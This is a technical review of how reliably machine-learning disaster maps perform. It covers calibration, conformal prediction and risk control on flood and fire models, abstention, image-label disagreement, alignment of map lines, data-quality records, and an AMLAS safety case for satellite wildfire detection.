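A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of 1,000 buildings that it gives an 80% probability of damage, about 800 should be damaged. A common way to correct an overconfident model is temperature scaling, which divides its log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled data held out of training. With a constant of 2, a probability of 95% becomes 81%. The ranking of the buildings stays the same, so a damaged building that the model ranked near the bottom of the list stays there.

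A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. In a town where 5% of buildings are damaged, a model that gives every building a 5% probability of damage is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide where to go.

Few developers seem to address calibration. The review *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026) coded 137 studies and recorded a method for expressing uncertainty in 16. Only two studies explicitly calibrated their probabilities. The review advises checking flood maps on held-out events or regions, at the thresholds people will act on.

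A model calibrated on past disasters can be miscalibrated for the next one. Chen and colleagues point out that in the BRIGHT Challenge, a model trained on a fixed mix of past events was miscalibrated for both the fire and the hurricane. *CanadaFireSat* (2025), a wildfire forecasting study, found that the best probability threshold was around 0.5 on the validation data but lower in a test year with extreme fires, so a service that kept the old threshold would have issued too few warnings that year. A single test can't show how quickly calibration gets worse. *ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of farm imagery, sets out to measure average and worst-case miscalibration as distribution shift becomes more severe. The same design would suit disaster models.

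### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* applies the standard version to flash floods. For building damage, it would work like this:

1. An analyst sets aside labelled buildings that the model has not trained on, say 99.
2. Each building gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to its true label. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
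3. For 90% coverage, the analyst takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new building, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

A building with probabilities of 0.93 for intact, 0.05 for damaged and 0.02 for destroyed gets the set {intact}. One with 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 gets {intact, damaged}, so the analyst knows to take a closer look.

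The guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where Y is the true label, C(X) is the set for image X, and α is the permitted error rate, here 10%. The reason is simple. If the new building comes from the same population as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a poor model, which will just produce larger sets.

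The guarantee requires the old and new buildings to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. A new disaster can break this assumption. Suppose the 99 buildings were in a fire and the new ones lost their roofs in a hurricane. If the model gives the true label a probability below 0.15 for 40% of the new buildings, the sets will contain the true label only 60% of the time, not the 90% stated on the map.

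The guarantee is also an average over all buildings. In a town where 5% of buildings are damaged, prediction sets that contain the correct label for 95% of the intact buildings and none of the damaged ones would satisfy it.

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes a partial remedy: giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This works if the weights are correct and only the mix of images has changed, so that a given image still implies the same damage. Neither condition is easy to establish on the first day of a disaster.

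### Tests on fires and floods

Conformal risk control, a related method, sets a threshold to limit the average share of cases a model misses. *Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping* (Dayan, 2026) applied it to models that predict where a wildfire will be the next day. At the usual threshold of 0.5, one network found 39% of the fire pixels. The method lowered the threshold to 0.002, which raised that share to 94.7%, close to the target of 95%. The network then flagged 15% of the map, but only about 5% of pixels were on fire, so roughly two thirds of the flagged area was a false alarm. Dayan took the training, calibration and test samples from a single dataset, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform in an unfamiliar kind of fire.

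Nisfer, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Sentinel-1 Flood Maps under Event Shift*, ran the harder test. They held out each of ten floods in turn, trained a radar model on the others, and aimed to miss at most 10% of the water in an average image. The rule for accepting a threshold was

(nR + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 0.10,

where n is the number of calibration images and R is the average share of water missed in them. The added 1 allows for a next image in which the model misses everything. With 10 calibration images, R can be at most 1%, and with 50 it can be 8.2%. With fewer than nine, no threshold satisfies the rule.

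For eight of the ten floods, the rule set the threshold to zero, which labels every pixel as flooded. These maps miss no water, but they cover 4 to 22 times its true area. For the Mekong flood, the overlap with the correct map fell from 0.86 at the usual threshold to 0.24. The researchers chose each threshold using only images of the other floods, so the held-out flood can't have caused the zero thresholds. In those other images, the model missed too much water even at 1/512, the lowest nonzero threshold they tried.

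For Somalia and Nigeria, the rule chose a threshold of 1/512, and the maps missed an average of 17% and 20% of the water per image. Nigeria had only four images, but Somalia had 26. These results don't disprove the guarantee, which covers an average rather than each flood. But they show a limit of confidence scores, because the model gave about a sixth of the water in Somalia a flood probability below 0.2%. A check for doubtful pixels would have accepted that water as dry land.

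Nisfer and colleagues then reset the threshold using labelled images from the new flood. They counted an attempt as successful if the threshold was above zero and the map met the target on the remaining images.

| Labelled images from the new flood | Floods | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 210 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 150 | 12 |
| 50 | 3 | 90 | 24 |

Every success in the table came from Paraguay, and even with 50 labelled images the median overlap there was only 0.27. In extra runs with smaller test sets and 20 labelled images, 11 of 30 attempts succeeded for the Mekong and 12 of 30 for Spain. Resetting the threshold doesn't change the model's scores, so it can't help if the model ranks water below dry land. Retraining with local labels, as HASTE and PANDA do, can change the scores, but Nisfer and colleagues didn't test that.

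Labels set aside for calibration cannot be used for training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Flood Segmentation from Sentinel 2 Observations with Conformal Prediction*, Konidakis, Panayidou and colleagues (2025) found that this limits the standard method when flood data is scarce. A cross-validated version, which rotates the data between calibration and training, gave a better balance.

### The cost of refusing to answer

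A model can also abstain from doubtful cases and leave them to a person. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between the share of cases a model answers and its accuracy on them. Abstaining is worthwhile only if the model's uncertainty estimates are sound. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that a model with poor estimates may abstain needlessly or fail to abstain when the risk is high.

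In *Quantifying and Communicating Uncertainty in SAR-Based Flood Mapping*, Li, Matgen and Chini (2026) tested abstention on radar images. Their method for detecting unfamiliar inputs had a ROC-AUC of 0.921, compared with 0.603 for an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose disagreement serves as a warning. Models trained on the same data can easily make the same mistake, so they may not disagree when they are wrong. When the system abstained on unfamiliar inputs, it missed 28.5% of the water where it did answer, down from 36.9% without abstention.

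Another of Dayan's experiments divided the map into areas to evacuate, areas to monitor and safe areas, and allowed fire to be up to 10% more or less common than in the calibration data. With that small allowance, no pixel qualified as safe. One network marked about 5% of the map for evacuation and abstained on the other 95%, leaving it for people to review. Dayan reports that this covers 100% of the fire, which is true only because no pixel was labelled safe.

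Abstentions also tend to cluster when conditions are worst and people are busiest. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per building and the model abstains on 20% of 10,000 buildings, the review takes about 17 hours. If a new disaster raises the share to 70%, the review takes about 58 hours.

In a search, a refusal leaves the sector's probability at 10%, as an empty result from a blind detector should, but with a refusal the planner knows that the probability has not changed. An empty result from a detector with a recall of 0.39 still lowers the probability to 6.3%. It is better to report that result with the recall measured for smoke than to withhold it, and to save refusals for conditions in which recall is near zero or unknown.

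Uncertainty can also guide where to collect data next. *Adaptive Sampling for Automated Post-Disaster Rapid Damage Assessment* (2026) describes a program that chooses each new observation to recover the damage map at the lowest cost. In one experiment, it mostly sampled along the boundaries of damaged areas. A drone team could use a similar rule to plan its next flight, which may be quicker than having someone study every doubtful picture.

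### What happens after a refusal

Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend against using a detector as the main search method in conditions where its recall is near zero, and say operators should know which conditions those are. They don't suggest abandoning the detectors, which help in daylight and are often the only coverage available in a large area.

A sound fallback needs a measured trigger, such as a light level, a replacement that doesn't fail for the same reason, and someone available to carry it out. A thermal camera is a good replacement in the dark but a poor one in thick fog, where a ground team may be the only option. In the search for AF 447, sonar could replace listening for the aircraft's beacons because it can find wreckage whether or not they work. Until the replacement search is done, the map should show the sector as unsearched, in a different colour from sectors where a working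 detector found nothing.

### What reviewers can catch

Human reviewers catch visible mistakes well, such as a rock marked as a person or a lawn graded as a roof. They can also tell when a picture is too dark or smoky to judge, and firefighting experts answered most questions about smoky frames on which the models failed. But a reviewer who sees only the model's findings can't notice a person it missed. To find that person, the reviewer would also have to check the frames where the model found nothing, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

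Sending only low-confidence cases to reviewers has a similar weakness. *DamageArbiter* (2026), a system that grades damage in street-view photographs, distinguishes ambiguous errors, where the model was uncertain between classes, from overconfident ones. Reviewers would see the ambiguous errors, but the overconfident ones would go onto the map without review. The system runs two models and uses a simple classifier to arbitrate only when they disagree, so the arbitrator never checks cases where both models make the same mistake.

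Reviewing a random sample of supposedly empty frames works when there are many targets. If 50 out of 1,000 such frames contain a damaged building, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one of the 1,000 frames shows a missing person, the same sample has a 6% chance of including it.

In that case it is better to test the detector on someone whose position is known. A colleague can lie down in ten different places in the search area while the drone flies over. If the detector misses all ten times, its recall in those conditions is probably below about 26%, and the planner should not use the clear-weather figure. The sonar team looking for AF 447 in August 2009 got a similar check by chance. Its sonar picked up objects as small as oil drums on the ocean floor, which confirmed that the sonar was working. Stone and colleagues assumed a 90% chance that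 it would have detected the wreckage if the wreckage had been there.

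## What must be known about the data before its output is used?

A drone team can test a detector on a colleague whose position it knows, but damage maps can rarely be checked against a known answer, because the labels used to train and score damage models usually come from people looking at images.

### Two labels for the same house

In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) compared damage labels from satellite and drone images of the same 15,814 buildings after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. About 90% of the buildings were photographed after Ian. Annotators used the same building outlines and the same scale for both sources: no damage, minor damage, major damage, destroyed, or "un-classified" for an outline with no building in it. Those who labelled the satellite images worked without seeing the drone images. The two labels differed for 29.02% of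 the buildings.

The 29% figure is the lowest of the audit's four estimates. Most buildings appeared in more than one satellite image, and this estimate used an image whose label matched the drone label wherever there was one. Using the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone flight gives 32%, which the researchers consider the most realistic figure. Picking images whose labels disagreed with the drone label gives 36%.

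Labels differed in only 7.4% of pairs of satellite images showing the same building. Manzini and colleagues take this as evidence that chance variation in labelling can't explain the gap between satellite and drone labels. However, their review committee looked at all the satellite images of a building side by side, which probably made those labels more alike. Two people working separately might have disagreed more often.

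Satellite labels generally show less damage than drone labels. According to the audit's summary, they under-report it by at least 20.43%, which seems to refer to a surplus of "no damage" labels, since the statistical test quoted with it is for that class. For major damage, the paper gives an under-reporting of 120% to 133%. This must mean that the drone images produced 2.2 to 2.3 times as many "major damage" labels as the satellite images, because a share of the drone labels couldn't exceed 100%. The numbers of "destroyed" labels hardly differed. A collapsed house is recognisable at 30 centimetres per pixel, but a few missing roof tiles may not be.

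The drone labels can be wrong even though the drone images are sharper, because a flood can ruin a ground floor and drain away, leaving a roof that looks intact from any height. Checking them requires ground-level labels, which record the conditions inspectors found on site. The audit had no ground-level labels, which agencies often withhold for privacy reasons or because of limits on sharing.

Even so, the disagreement puts a lower limit on the errors. If each building has one correct label, at least one of the two sources is wrong wherever they differ. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 29%, so at least one source has an error rate of 14.5% or more. The disagreement doesn't set a similar upper limit, because both sources can also be wrong where they agree.

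### What this does to accuracy figures

The audit lists 11 public datasets of overhead images for damage assessment, including xBD and BRIGHT, whose labels all come from images. A model's score on such a dataset measures how well it matches an annotator's reading of an image, which can differ a good deal from how well it matches the actual damage.

Suppose the labels in a test set are right for 70% of buildings, and a model matches 90% of them. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 60%, if all of its mismatches fall on correct labels, to 80%, if they all fall on wrong labels and the model is right each time. A second model that matches only 80% of the labels has a true accuracy between 50% and 90%, so it could be the better of the two. For this reason, Manzini and colleagues question the value of a ten-point gain in agreement with the labels when the labels are this uncertain.

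Label quality also depends on who made and checked the labels. In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) followed 74,128 labels through the process that produced one of these datasets. Of the 187 annotators, 179 were school students who had about seven minutes of instruction. They typically spent two seconds or less on each outline. One reviewer then checked each image tile, and a committee went over the result.

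| Source of image | Initial labels that the committee changed | Labels it changed after one review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | Unknown | 6.85% |
| Crewed aircraft | 25.27% | 14.05% |
| Satellite | 36.95% | 20.86% |

When a reviewer had changed a satellite label, the committee kept the reviewer's version in 77% of cases. The committee changed a fifth of the labels that the reviewer had left alone, and these made up most of its changes. An agency that has one person check a satellite damage map should therefore expect that person to miss many doubtful labels.

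The committee's labels are not ground truth either, and the three sources covered different disasters and had different annotators, so coarse resolution may not be the only reason for the pattern.

### Comparisons with inspections

*When Satellite and Street Views Disagree* (Yang and Zou, 2026) compares two models for grading buildings after the 2025 Eaton Fire near Los Angeles. One was trained on satellite images and the other on photographs taken by Cal Fire inspectors. The labels were the grades the inspectors had given the buildings from the ground. On 1,984 test pairs, the satellite model matched 92.9% of the inspectors' labels and the ground-level model matched 93.1%.

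After a fire that burns houses to the ground, a satellite image seems to contain most of the information needed to grade damage coarsely. But the models learned from about 6,500 labelled pairs from the same fire, which no agency has on the first day. Yang and Zou also merged the inspectors' six grades into three, which removed many of the hardest distinctions.

The ground-photograph model and the satellite model disagreed on 9.6% of the pairs. Each was right in about half of those cases, so always trusting one would have been no better than always trusting the other. Choosing the right model each time would have given 96% accuracy on these cases, while the best method of combining the two reached 77%.

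Hurricanes look harder, since the models disagreed on a third of the test pairs after Hurricane Ian. The labels record how much damage people perceived in street-level panoramas, so we cannot use them to compare either view with an inspection. Yang and Zou also found that 299 of the 300 test panoramas came from photo sequences that also supplied training data. With a stricter split, every model's score fell by 0.05 to 0.10.

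Evidence from the 2023 earthquake in Turkey is less encouraging, though very thin. *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) is the source of the 43% recall for the Microsoft lab's map of health facilities. The study had ground reports for only 13 dialysis centres, and judged the other 25 facilities, all hospitals, from satellite images. Its percentages imply that the map found all three hospitals that looked damaged from above, but none of the four dialysis centres reported damaged on the ground. A map by Google found two of the three hospitals and one of the four dialysis centres.

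Seven damaged facilities are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the 95% interval for the 43% runs from 10% to 82%. Hospitals are also larger than most dialysis centres, so their damage may be easier to see. But one would expect the contrast if people checking satellite images overlook the same damage as the model.

Even inspections need interpretation before they can serve as a reference. For the tornado in Rolling Fork, the only HASTE response in the earlier table with field data, the researchers had 909 inspection labels and applied each one to any building within 20 metres. According to Manzini and colleagues, 830 labels had a match, and the average precision was 0.81 or 0.86 depending on how the inspectors' grades were converted to "damaged" and "undamaged". Cal Fire calls a structure destroyed when more than half of it is damaged, whereas the scale in the hurricane audit uses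 the word only for complete loss. Inspectors could correctly give a house with 60% damage and standing walls a different label on each scale.

Limited access to inspection data is another obstacle to testing damage maps. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) compared a damage map of the Palisades Fire with the official inspections only by eye, because the raw data was not public. By August 2026, *Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss* (2026) had retrieved 12,137 inspection records for that fire from an official service. Maps could be tested against inspections much sooner if agencies agreed in advance to share inspectors' grades and locations.

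### Lines that miss the road

A correct label is still harmful if it ends up on the wrong object. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use* (2025) shows seven buildings in a drone map from Tioga County, Pennsylvania. Six of them got a different label when their outlines were out of place.

Roads have the same problem. In *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) labelled 657 kilometres of road in 52 drone maps from ten disasters. The road lines came mostly from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map, and many did not lie on the roads in the images. The team made 9,184 corrections to align them. Without these corrections, 59 kilometres of line would have fallen outside a strip 7.2 metres wide, the nominal width of a two-lane road. About 11 kilometres of blocked, flooded or damaged road, 8% of all such road,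 would have got the wrong label.

Shifting the whole map by a fixed amount doesn't correct the misalignment in drone maps, because the error varies from place to place. The researchers write that satellite images don't have this uneven misalignment.

To measure the effect on accuracy, Manzini and colleagues ran 18 models with and without the corrections. They report an average loss of 5.596% in the overlap score, which seems to be relative to the original score. The average absolute loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.014 when the models chose among three classes and 0.0003 when they chose among ten.

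These averages understate the problem. Two of the 18 "models" are random guessers, whose scores don't depend on alignment. In the ten-class task, four of the eight trained designs scored 0.091, which is what a model would score by labeling every road clear if about 91% of the road length were clear. A model that gives the same answer everywhere doesn't score lower when the lines move.

The scores for each class tell more. The table shows them for the three-class model that the team used at Hurricanes Debby and Helene.

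| Condition of the road | Overlap, corrected lines | Overlap, uncorrected lines |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.839 | 0.825 |
| Partly affected | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Wholly affected, or impossible to judge | 0.160 | 0.105 |

The score for clear roads barely changes, while the score for the worst roads falls by a third from an already low level. The model hardly ever identifies partly affected roads correctly, with or without the corrections.

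Responders at the two hurricanes distrusted the results when they saw lines beside the roads. They also said they checked roads marked as damaged but largely ignored those marked as clear. So if a misplaced line makes a blocked road appear clear, the error may go unnoticed until a driver reaches the blockage.

### A record for every image

Much of this could be caught with a short record that travels with each image or map. It needs seven entries.

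| Entry | What to write down | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Time of capture | Date, hour and time zone, for every part of a combined map | Treating a flood that has drained, or a road that crews have cleared, as current |
| Ground sample distance | Width of a pixel in centimetres, as captured and as delivered | Running a model on images much coarser than its training data, as at Dekle Beach |
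| Compression | File format, quality setting and any resizing | Trusting detail that compression has removed |
| Cloud or smoke | Share of the area hidden, with a mask showing where | Counting hidden buildings as undamaged |
| Alignment error | Typical and largest offset in metres, measured at points across the map | Grading a lawn, a verge or the neighbour's roof |
| Age of the base map | Source and date of the building outlines and road lines | Missing new buildings, or reporting ones that had gone before the disaster |
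| Areas not covered | Boundary of the area imaged, with gaps and failed images | Reading "no damage reported" as "no damage" |

The time of capture matters most in floods. The audit's satellite images were taken between five days before and two days after the drone flights, and the researchers had to drop one set of images because the water had changed too much between the satellite and drone captures.

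The delivered ground sample distance isn't enough on its own, because shrinking an image and then enlarging it again leaves small pixels but removes the detail. Heavy compression has a similar effect, so it needs a separate entry.

The alignment error should be stated in metres. *Challenges and Research Directions* reports an average correction of 30.56 pixels at Dekle Beach, which is about 0.9 metres at 3 centimetres per pixel and 7.7 metres at 25.3 centimetres per pixel. The tolerable error depends on the size of the object. A line along the middle of a 7.2-metre-wide road leaves the road if it shifts sideways by more than 3.6 metres, and shifting the outline of a 10-metre-wide house sideways by 3 metres puts 30% of it off the house.

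An analyst can measure the offset by choosing 20 buildings or junctions spread across the map and comparing each with its mapped outline or line. If all 20 are within the tolerance, probably no more than about 14% of the map's objects are outside it. The check takes a few minutes, but it can miss a small area with a large error.

The base map can distort a damage count before any model has run. Ramachandran and colleagues divided the Turkish cities they studied into cells of 0.125 square kilometres, which contained an average of 36 buildings in the Microsoft data and 98 in the Google data. In 13 of the 50 facilities they examined closely, the Microsoft data had joined several smaller buildings into one outline with a single damage estimate.

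Areas the data does not cover are easy to overlook because the map shows nothing there. Copernicus damage maps usually mark buildings with points for "destroyed", "damaged" and "possibly damaged". Cioppa and colleagues point out that anything unmarked could be intact, background, or a place that nobody examined. *Explainable GeoAI* handles this better for the Palisades Fire by treating every structure outside the inspections as unknown. The HASTE maps of Jamaica likewise gave buildings under cloud their own label, including 17,000 of the 61,000 in Montego Bay.

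The model needs its own entry stating whether its labels came from satellite images, drone images or inspections. Manzini and colleagues recommend telling decision-makers that labels from images may differ from an inspector's. They also advise against giving a single label based on a single view. A map could show "minor or major damage" where the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two.

### What the standards ask for

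Most of these entries have a counterpart in ISO 19157, the international standard for geographic data quality, which covers completeness, accuracy of position, correctness of labels and quality of dates. The standard lets the people who produce and use the data decide how much error is acceptable. This suits an emergency, since a map for planning a helicopter survey can be much rougher than one for deciding on grants. Checking labels under the standard requires reference data to compare them with, which damage maps usually lack.

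ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning, is more useful before a disaster than during one. It covers the management of data throughout its life and the properties of a whole dataset, such as how well it represents the cases a model will be used on. A developer can use it to find out that a training set has no mountains or no undamaged towns, a gap that can't be fixed on the day of a flood.

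The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, through which space agencies coordinate their work, publishes specifications for analysis-ready data. The specifications for optical images call for documented corrections and a mask that marks cloud and missing pixels. A responder who receives such a product already has several entries of the record. The specifications are for satellite products, so a drone team has to produce the equivalent itself. They also don't cover whether the building outlines are up to date.

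In 2020, the UN agencies for telecommunications, weather and the environment set up a joint group on AI for natural disaster management, with data as one of its main topics. Reports from such groups are preliminary work for standards and are not binding. A disaster response agency can use them to plan its data collection, but it still has to set its own limits for rejecting an image.

### How mapping services check their work

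The emergency mapping services of Copernicus and UNOSAT, the UN satellite centre, rely mainly on experts to interpret images. Copernicus can deliver a damage map within a few hours of receiving an image, but Cioppa and colleagues describe the process as slow, costly and hard to scale when several disasters coincide.

An international working group on emergency mapping has given interpreters a common damage scale with definitions and example pictures. Its categories are destroyed, damaged, possibly damaged, and no visible damage. "No visible damage" is more cautious than "undamaged", because a roof may hide damage. "Possibly damaged" is harder to use because it describes the interpreter's doubt rather than the state of the building. Some researchers who train models on such maps count those buildings as intact.

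Copernicus also has independent teams check a sample of its maps after delivery. These checks can improve later maps but come too late for the first decisions. UNOSAT commonly prints a notice on its rapid maps that the analysis is preliminary and still needs validation in the field. Unlike a mask of hidden areas or a measured offset, this notice doesn't show which part of the map is likely to be wrong.

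### What can wait and what cannot

The responders at Debby and Helene named no fixed level of accuracy, but they tolerated more errors when the results came earlier. That is reasonable when a wrong label only sends a crew to an intact house, since the crew can correct the map, but less so when the error hides a place that needs help, because no crew goes there to discover it.

This suggests that, in the first hours, a check can wait if people will notice and correct any error it would have caught as they work, but not if skipping it would make missing information look like good news.

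Under this rule, an agency can put off distinguishing minor from major damage, correcting every outline, and having a committee review every label. For 10,000 buildings, that review alone would take several people days. The agency can release the count of damaged buildings as a range.

Before using the output, the agency must record the time of capture, the pixel width, the hidden areas and the areas not covered. This takes minutes, and without it an old image or a cloud can be mistaken for an undamaged district. The agency must also do the 20-point alignment check first. If the check fails, the agency can still publish the image for people to read and hold back the labels until someone has corrected the outlines.

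A reviewer should also check some of the buildings marked as undamaged before the map is released, because crews will not visit them. The sample should include isolated cases as well as whole streets, since a sample from one flattened street would not reveal errors on damaged buildings whose neighbours have a different level of damage. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) reports that models gave the correct level to only 38% to 47% of such buildings.

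When images come from more than one source, reviewers could start where the sources disagree. In the Eaton Fire, areas where the satellite and ground-level models disagreed more tended to have more damage, with a correlation of 0.615 across 25 map tiles. Low confidence was a poor guide to damage there, because the models were most confident in the worst-hit areas, where houses that had burned to the ground were easy to classify. The link between disagreement and damage was weaker after Hurricane Milton and could have been due to chance.

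The requirements become stricter as decisions become harder to reverse. A map with a complete record and a quick check is enough for choosing where to send the next drone or survey team. Dividing supplies between towns also requires a labelled sample from each town to correct the counts. For decisions about a single home, such as a grant or a demolition, an inspector should visit. After Hurricane Laura, agencies relied on drone images instead, and owners lost houses that could have been repaired.

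## How can an agency establish that a system is fit for use?

A data record shows what an image covers and how sharp it is, but the agency still has to decide whether the model analysing the image is good enough to use when dispatching a fire crew. Engineers in aviation, rail and defence make this kind of decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. For example, an agency could not make a safety case for using a detector at night if the detector had been tested only in daylight.

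The argument starts from one broad claim, such as "this system finds enough fires to be safe". Its writers break that claim into smaller ones until each is supported by a test result or a document, so a reader can see which claim has the weakest support. *Safe AI* (2022) stresses that the evidence concerns the product itself. For example, a certificate that the developers followed good practice doesn't show that their detector finds smoke.

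### The six stages of AMLAS

Engineers have long written safety cases for ordinary software, but neural networks break their assumptions. Nobody can review a network's numbers line by line as they would review code, and the usual measures of how much of a program the tests have covered are meaningless. Researchers at the University of York therefore developed AMLAS, a method for machine-learning components that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues describe in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It has six stages:

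1. The team lists what the whole system must do to be safe and decides which of those duties fall on the model.
2. It turns each duty into something measurable, such as a minimum share of fires found, and lists the conditions in which the model must achieve it.
3. It specifies what the data must contain, then builds separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
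4. The developers train candidate models, choose one and record their reasons.
5. People independent of the developers test the model on verification data that the developers have never seen.
6. The team installs the model in the real system, tests it in realistic scenarios and sets up monitoring.

Each stage adds a piece to the written argument, and a failure can send the team back to an earlier stage.

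Meaning easily gets lost in stage 2. A fire service wants to hear about fires that need a crew, but the University of York's satellite model can only detect pixels that resemble active fire, and it can't distinguish a wildfire from a controlled burn. According to the university's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, the developers accepted this limit and had the satellite send a compressed image with each alert so that an expert on the ground could judge.

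### A safety case for satellite wildfire detection

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies all six stages to a planned constellation of eight small satellites over Oregon. Each satellite carries a camera for visible and infrared light and a neural network that searches the images for wildfires on board. A satellite can send about 30 images during an eight-minute pass over the ground station, while 30 text alerts take only 0.12 seconds to send.

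The team identified two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or they go to one that doesn't exist. Four requirements follow from these.

| Requirement on the whole system | Requirement on the model | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a fire within 200 m | Mark no point 6 pixels or more outside the real fire | 6 pixels are 180 m |
| Alert the services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None | Depends on satellite passes and communications |
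| Identify 95% of the active fires the instrument captures | Detect 95% of fires that pass a standard infrared test | NASA's fire service, FIRMS, misses 5% |
| Raise no more false alarms than the existing service | At most 52 false alarms a month | FIRMS average for the United States |

The limit on false alarms is far too high. FIRMS averages 52 false alarms a month across the whole country, and the team set the same limit for Oregon, which has less than 3% of the country's area. A limit proportional to area would be one or two a month.

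Hawkins and colleagues leave the three-hour limit to a safety case for the whole system, which they don't present. The limit looks very hard to meet. The eight satellites circle the Earth every 94 minutes, so together they cross Oregon's latitude in daylight about 123 times a day, each time photographing a strip at most 32.5 kilometres wide. Pointing straight down, they would cover about 4,000 of the 29,000 kilometres around the globe at that latitude each day, and would photograph a given forest about once a week. The satellites can turn towards chosen targets, so three hours may be possible for a few places, but not for the whole state.

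### What the tests found

On 1,000 labelled image tiles, the model missed the fire in 8 and raised no false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that it found 99.2% of the fires. That figure is correct only if every tile contained a fire, and they don't say how many did. Still, the model would fall short of the 95% requirement only if fewer than 160 tiles contained a fire.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence. The team counted a false alarm only if the fire-free areas in the model's output and in the label overlapped by less than 99%. In a fire-free tile of 48 by 48 pixels, the model could mark 23 pixels, or about two hectares, as burning and the team would not count a false alarm. A program also generated the labels, and the University of York warns that some probably show fires where there were none.

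A team from another organisation then chose verification images covering five types of land and three levels of cloud, with small fires, large fires or no fire. The model failed on every urban image, with many false alarms over greater Tokyo. It failed on only one other image, where it put the fire in the wrong position. The urban failures may have been caused by training labels that wrongly marked intense city heat as fire. Hawkins and colleagues say the safety case should state that the model is unsuitable for urban areas.

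The verification images also didn't cover all of the stated operating conditions. The model is supposed to work on fires at least 30 metres across, at several times of day and in every season. The verification team selected fires under 30 metres, which are outside the claim, or over 100 metres, and didn't select by time of day or season. The independent test therefore provides no evidence on fires of 30 to 100 metres, for which an early alert would be most useful. Even a test with one fire for every combination of land, size and cloud would include only 30 fires. Detecting all 30 would support, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least about 90%, which is below the required rate of 95%.

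For the last test, the team ran the model on satellite hardware with real images of Oregon. The team had planned to compare the results with FIRMS data, but the images and the data came from different times, so people judged the results by eye at three levels of strictness.

| Standard | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The critical result was nearly twice the limit of 52 false alarms a month, though Hawkins and colleagues write that it "marginally missed" the limit. They describe the 921 detections behind it as coming from a single pass, and a second pass like it would exceed the monthly limit even under the moderate standard. The count of misses also leaves out any fire that the sensor failed to record, because the judges looked at the same images as the model.

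Nobody had yet put the model on a satellite, so the case has no evidence from operation.

### Fires that aren't "visible"

York's online guidance applies all four system requirements to a "visible active fire", while the published paper uses "active wildfire". The difference matters little for the 95% detection rate, because both versions count only fires that the instrument has acquired. The model's own requirement is narrower, since a fire must also pass the infrared test to count. Thick cloud blocks the wavelengths used in that test, so neither version counts a fire beneath it. The listed operating conditions include images with over 80% cloud, but in practice that can only cover fires in gaps between the clouds.

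Under the paper's wording, a system fails the three-hour limit if a fire burns undetected beneath cloud for a day. Under the online wording it doesn't, at least while the cloud remains. If the cloud clears after ten hours, it is unclear how the limit applies, because the three hours since the fire started have already passed.

The listed conditions don't include smoke. The model uses shortwave infrared, which passes through thin smoke, so it can probably detect many fires behind thin smoke, but the case includes no test of this. In later testing, a related model that maps burnt ground mistook thick smoke or cloud for damage. The claim also excludes night, low-intensity fires and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres, so it doesn't cover most fires just after they start.

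These exclusions are reasonable, since no optical model can find a fire under thick cloud. But the agency has to read the 95% together with the share of fires it applies to:

share of all fires found = share within the claim × recall on those fires.

Suppose 100 fires start in a month. Cloud hides 25 of them, and another 25 burn only at night. If the model finds 95% of the remaining 50, it meets its requirement even though it has found only 47 or 48 of the 100 fires.

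The agency must cover the others by different means. Ground cameras can watch below a high cloud layer, thermal satellites can detect fires at night, and patrol aircraft or lookouts can check smoky valleys. In cities, emergency calls usually come quickly. The satellite service also has to report which areas it couldn't observe on each pass so the agency knows where to send the patrol.

### An outline for a camera network

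The agency's part of the argument can be much shorter than York's. For example, a county might want software to search for smoke in images from its hilltop cameras. The figures in this outline are invented, and a real county would set its own.

| Part of the argument | What the county writes down |
|---|---|
| Intended decision | A dispatcher sends one engine to check a plume. Nobody uses the software to cancel a response or declare an area safe. |
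| Operating conditions | The plume is within 15 km of a camera, and a landmark at that distance is visible in the image. |
| Minimum recall | A separate figure for each condition, measured ten minutes after the plume comes into view, with at most ten false alarms per reviewer per shift. |
| Test on unseen events | Fires from the latest season, on cameras that supplied no training images, with a result for each fire. |
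| Fallback | A named alternative for each condition, with someone on duty to provide it. |
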